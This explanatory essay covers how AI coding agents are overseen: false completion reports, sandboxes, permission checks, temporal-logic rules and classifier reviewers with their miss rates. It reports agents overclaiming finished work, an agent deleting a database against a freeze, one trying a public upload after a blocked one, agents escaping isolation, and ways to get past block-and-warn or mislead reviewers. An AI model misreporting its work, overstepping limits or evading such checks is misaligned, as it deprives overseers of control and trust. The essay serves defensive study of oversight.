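To call a false report deceptive, a researcher would need evidence that the agent had the correct information when it wrote the report, and that the falsehood depended on who would read it. To test the first condition, the researcher could ask the agent, right after it reports, to name the files it skipped. To test the second, the researcher could tell some agents that a program will compare their reports with the log. If those agents reported accurately, forgetting would be an unlikely cause of the other agents' false reports, though the warning might also have made the warned agents check their work more carefully.

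The direction of the errors also helps distinguish forgetting from deception. Random forgetting should sometimes make an agent deny work it did. Xu and colleagues leave this combination, the fourth in the table, out of their study. Errors that all favour the agent would be evidence against forgetting, but they wouldn't prove deception, because a trained habit of claiming success would have the same effect.

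The cause of a mismatch between an agent's report and the log affects the choice of remedy more than the need for a check. A running list of opened files would help an agent that forgets, and clearer instructions would help one that misunderstood. A deceptive agent might still misreport its work despite both, and it would also have a reason to falsify the log.

### Admissions as evidence

OverclaimBench gives a rough estimate of how far to trust an agent's claim that it finished. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if agents made the claim in all 366 complete runs, it was true in only 366 of 775 cases, or 47%. Across all runs, 32% were complete, so the claim added some information but not enough to rely on.

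An agent's admission of a gap deserves more weight than its claim of completion, because agents in these studies tend to claim too much. A false admission also does less harm, since it only wastes some of the user's time on a check, whereas a false claim of completion can hide a serious defect. OverclaimBench can't show how often agents make false admissions, because the researchers classed every run that opened all the files as complete, whatever the agent wrote about it.

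The most useful admissions also show users what to check next. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. A user could then ask a person or another agent to check those 113. An admission can also reveal a breach that other checks miss. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor flagged the research model's break-in only because the model had written that it had caused harm.

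The Replit case shows that each part of an agent's admission needs to be checked separately. The agent correctly said it had deleted the data, which its user could confirm, but it was wrong about the consequences, which depended on facts it didn't have. Its explanation that it panicked is the least useful part, since models often leave the real influences on their decisions out of their explanations. Someone who receives such an admission should stop the agent and preserve the log, then use the platform's own records to find out what the agent damaged and whether a backup exists.

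The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that a run was complete. GPT-5.6-luna admitted the gap in 3 of its 78 incomplete runs and completed 22 others. If none of the complete runs contained an admission, 23% of the runs without one (22 of 97) were complete, almost the same as the 22% for all its runs.

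## Limits enforced on AI agents by sandboxes and checked tool calls

A log can prove that an agent deleted a database, as Replit's agent did, but only after the data is gone. To enforce a limit such as Lemkin's freeze, developers can have the software around the agent check each *tool call* (a single request to run a program, read a file or contact a service) before carrying it out. The software can also run the agent's commands in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks anything outside set limits.

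### What a sandbox restricts

The table compares the sandboxes of two coding agents, using Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex. A *proxy* is a program that relays network traffic and can block it.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Commands can change files only in the working folder | The same by default, and the folders with the project's history and Codex's settings are read-only |
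| Network | Approved sites only, through a proxy outside the sandbox | Off unless the user turns it on, with an optional list of permitted sites |
| Programs | The limits also cover every program that a command starts | The network rules cover these programs too |
| Credentials | The online version keeps them outside the sandbox | The online version removes them before the agent starts |

File limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent with an open connection could send out any secret file it can read, and an agent that can change system files could remove the network limit.

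In the online version of Claude Code, the agent can use an account without holding the account's key. The agent sends its changes to a proxy, which checks that they are going to the permitted branch (a separate line of development) and only then adds the real key. The key is kept out of the sandbox, so an attacker who takes control of the agent cannot steal it from there.

A sandbox can enforce limits without interpreting the agent's intent, an advantage it shares with the simplex architecture in NASA's drone unit. But it may cover less than its user assumes. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to commands, while its file-editing tools and any external tool servers run directly on the user's computer. Running the whole program inside a container or virtual machine puts these tools and servers under the same limits.

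If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Anthropic provides a setting that makes the program quit instead. Railway track circuits, by contrast, are designed so that a fault sets the signal to stop.

### One tool call from request to result

Suppose Claude Code's sandbox is on and the agent wants to upload a test report to a website. The model can't upload anything itself. It writes a request that names a tool and a command, and the program around it has to carry the request out. In its documentation for developers who build their own agents with Claude, Anthropic gives the order of the checks:

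1. Custom checks that the developer has written, called hooks, run first. A hook can allow the call, refuse it or leave it to the next step.
2. The program compares the call with the deny rules. A match blocks the call, even if the user has switched approval requests off.
3. The permission mode applies. One mode approves everything that gets this far, another approves file operations, and others pass the call on.
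4. A matching allow rule approves the call.
5. If none of these has settled the matter, a function that the developer supplies makes the decision, for example by asking the user. In a mode that never asks, the program refuses the call.

If no rule mentions the upload and the user approves it, the command starts inside the sandbox. Its connection then reaches the proxy, which checks the website against the approved list. If the site isn't listed, the user gets a second question, about the site. The agent receives either the command's output or a refusal, and after a refusal it can look for another way to finish the task.

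Claude Code also has rules that make it always ask the user for approval. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A user could allow every command of the version-control program git but deny "git push", which sends changes to another computer. A push matches both rules, so Claude Code applies the deny rule and blocks it.

Anthropic points out that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. A written instruction, such as Lemkin's, affects what the model tries to do but not what the program permits.

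### Approval fatigue

Most requests are harmless, so the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's requests doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves a higher share, about 99%, of the requests it receives.

Anthropic's study of paid testers is better evidence. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back when asked to approve a whole piece of work.

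The same study shows that an inattentive person adds little to an automatic check. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Tired users also loosen the rules. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approval requests. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among the company's staff, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

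A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests because actions inside it are safe enough to run without approval. Anthropic reports 84% fewer requests in its internal use. Users who see fewer requests have more reason to read each one.

### A rule about the order of actions

Allow and deny rules usually check one call at a time, but some limits depend on earlier calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses such limits in *temporal logic*, a notation for what must be true at each step of a sequence. Here the sequence is the agent's record of tool calls, which includes each call's name, inputs, result and position.

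"No payment before approval" can use an operator called *weak until*, written W:

(not pay) W approve

Here "pay" is true at a step where the agent makes a payment, and "approve" is true at a step where an approval arrives. The rule forbids payments at any step before the first approval. If no approval ever arrives, the agent must never pay.

| Calls in order | Result |
|---|---|
| Open invoice, get approval, pay | Kept |
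| Open invoice, pay, get approval | Broken at the payment |
| Open invoice, stop | Kept, because the agent never paid |
| Get approval for A, pay A, pay B | Kept, though nobody approved B |

The last row reveals a gap in the rule. The developer can close it by applying the rule to each invoice x separately:

for every invoice x: (not pay(x)) W approve(x)

To enforce the rule, the software adds the proposed call to the record and tests whether any continuation could still satisfy the rule. If the record contains only "open invoice" and the agent proposes "pay", a later approval could not satisfy the rule, so the software blocks the payment.

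Other rules can't be tested this way. The software can't block any call for breaking the rule "Every payment must eventually have a receipt", because the receipt may still come. It can judge that rule only at the end of the run. Requiring the receipt within three steps would reveal a breach sooner, but the agent would already have paid.

Small choices in wording can make a rule wrong. If "approve" means only that the agent called the approval tool, the rule allows an agent to pay after being refused. AgentLTL's built-in Before condition counts as false if either call never happens, so it would penalize an agent that asked for approval, was refused and correctly didn't pay.

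### Seven models under the same rules

Elkoussy and Perez tested enforcement on 12 kinds of task that required up to 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as "tool_a". For each task, a program worked out a correct sequence of calls and generated the rules from it. The same rules then applied in three settings:

- **Scoring afterwards:** the agent runs freely, and the software checks the record at the end.
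- **Block-and-warn:** the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent. If the agent's next call is identical, the software treats it as a deliberate override and runs it.
- **Soft-block:** the software blocks the call and lets the agent try again, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Each of the seven models made 360 runs in each setting, or 7,560 in all. Every rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

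compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

An agent that breaks one rule of weight 3, out of a total weight of 30, scores 0.9. An average score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that nine runs in ten kept every rule.

| Model | Compliance: afterwards / block-and-warn / soft-block | Correct answers: afterwards / block-and-warn / soft-block |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.717 / 0.623 | 33% / 30% / 28% |
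| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.961 / 0.877 | 51% / 91% / 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.829 / 0.799 | 43% / 40% / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.867 / 0.530 | 56% / 79% / 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.896 / 0.937 | 99% / 84% / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.823 / 0.739 | 94% / 71% / 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.891 / 0.724 | 83% / 77% / 60% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, and the average rose from 0.76 to 0.85. Correct answers increased for only two models, but by enough to raise the average from 65% to 67%. The paper's claim that block-and-warn helps most models on both measures doesn't match these figures. Soft-block left average compliance almost unchanged at 0.75 and reduced correct answers for every model, to 52% on average.

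DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results suggest that enforcement can reduce correct answers by steering a model away from call sequences that would have worked. Without enforcement, the model got 94% of the answers right with a compliance score of only 0.735, so it often reached the right result by a sequence other than the expected one. When block-and-warn forced it towards the expected sequence, its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points. The order of calls may be a formality in an arithmetic task, but making a payment before approval is a breach even if the amount is right.

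Agents rarely used the override, repeating a blocked call in about 2% of some 135,000 cases. Still, an agent can get past block-and-warn by repeating the call, so a firm limit on payments needs a block that agents can't override. AgentLTL defines such a setting, which ends the run at the first violation, but the experiment didn't include it.

### Bounds that the record can't settle

Fixed rules suit any limit that can be checked from the record of calls alone, such as limits on which tools the agent uses, on which files, how often and in what order. Examples are "send at most 20 emails" and "delete nothing outside the temporary folder".

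The rule "Delete only what is no longer needed" cannot be checked from the record alone, because the record doesn't show whether somebody still needs a file. AgentLTL lets developers add their own true-or-false tests, so a rule could include one called "needed", but somebody would still have to write a program that correctly determines whether a file is needed.

A developer can replace a limit based on whether files are needed with one that is easier to measure, such as "delete only files that nobody has opened for a year". This would let the agent delete a property deed that its owner looks at once a decade, and it would protect junk that a backup program opens every night. It may be safer to let the agent move files only to a folder from which their owner can restore them for 30 days, because the owner can then undo a wrong judgement about which files are needed.

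Vague requests cause the same difficulty. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A rule against all deletions would have stopped both agents, but it would also have stopped them from doing what the users asked.

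### A second model as the judge

The separate models that review actions for Claude Code and Codex can judge cases like these. Claude Code sends most shell commands and web requests to its classifier, but it allows reading files and editing those inside the project without review.

Codex normally asks for a review only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewer returns a decision with a reason, and after a refusal the agent must find a safer way or ask the user. OpenAI notes that replacing the human reviewer with a model doesn't widen the sandbox. If the reviewer crashes or times out, the action doesn't run.

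In an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused the other seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. The second rechecks only the actions the first has flagged. This reduces wrong blocks to 0.4%, but raises the share of real unwanted actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

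| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic actions that go beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in a page or file for the agent to read. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data. The rate rises to 9.8% if destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block.

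The companies used different tests, so readers can't use the table to rank their reviewers. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that Anthropic's classifier missed significantly more than the company had reported.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without the classifier, so it had almost nothing to block. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, because 19% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without it.

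A model that judges requests can weigh intentions that a fixed rule can't express, but it gives no guarantee. Testers at OpenAI misled the reviewer into approving commands that it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer isn't a defence against a model that hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look routine or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Fixed rules are better where the limit is clear enough to write down. Claude Code now combines the two. Its developers intend the classifier never to approve a certain category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

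### Wrong rules, permitted routes and the cost of blocking

Enforcement can fail because nobody has tested it, as with the open connection in Anthropic's security exercises. Codex includes a command that runs any program in Codex's sandbox, so a developer can check that a forbidden connection is blocked after every change to the settings.

A permitted route can also allow more than its owner intended. OpenAI allows its own agents to reach expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But one code-sharing site may hold both a company's private project and pages that anyone can read, and a rule that checks only the site's name cannot distinguish between them. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. A list of permitted sites that included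 that one would have allowed the upload.

An agent can also affect the computer outside its sandbox through files it is allowed to change. For example, an agent confined to a project folder can edit the code there, and a person may later run that code outside the sandbox with full access to the computer. Someone therefore has to review the code before it leaves the sandbox, even if the agent never broke a rule.

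The isolation itself may not hold either: OpenAI's agents got past theirs in July 2026.

Stricter limits can also block harmless actions. If 500 harmless actions in a long session reach Anthropic's classifier, an error rate of 0.4% means about two wrong refusals. The agent usually needs only one retry after each, because it can try another approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present.

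Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run partway through a series of dependent steps can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, if an agent changing a traveller's flight cancels the old booking and the software enforcing its limits then blocks the new one, the traveller has no flight. The software can avoid this by checking both steps before it allows the cancellation, or by making the agent secure the new booking first.
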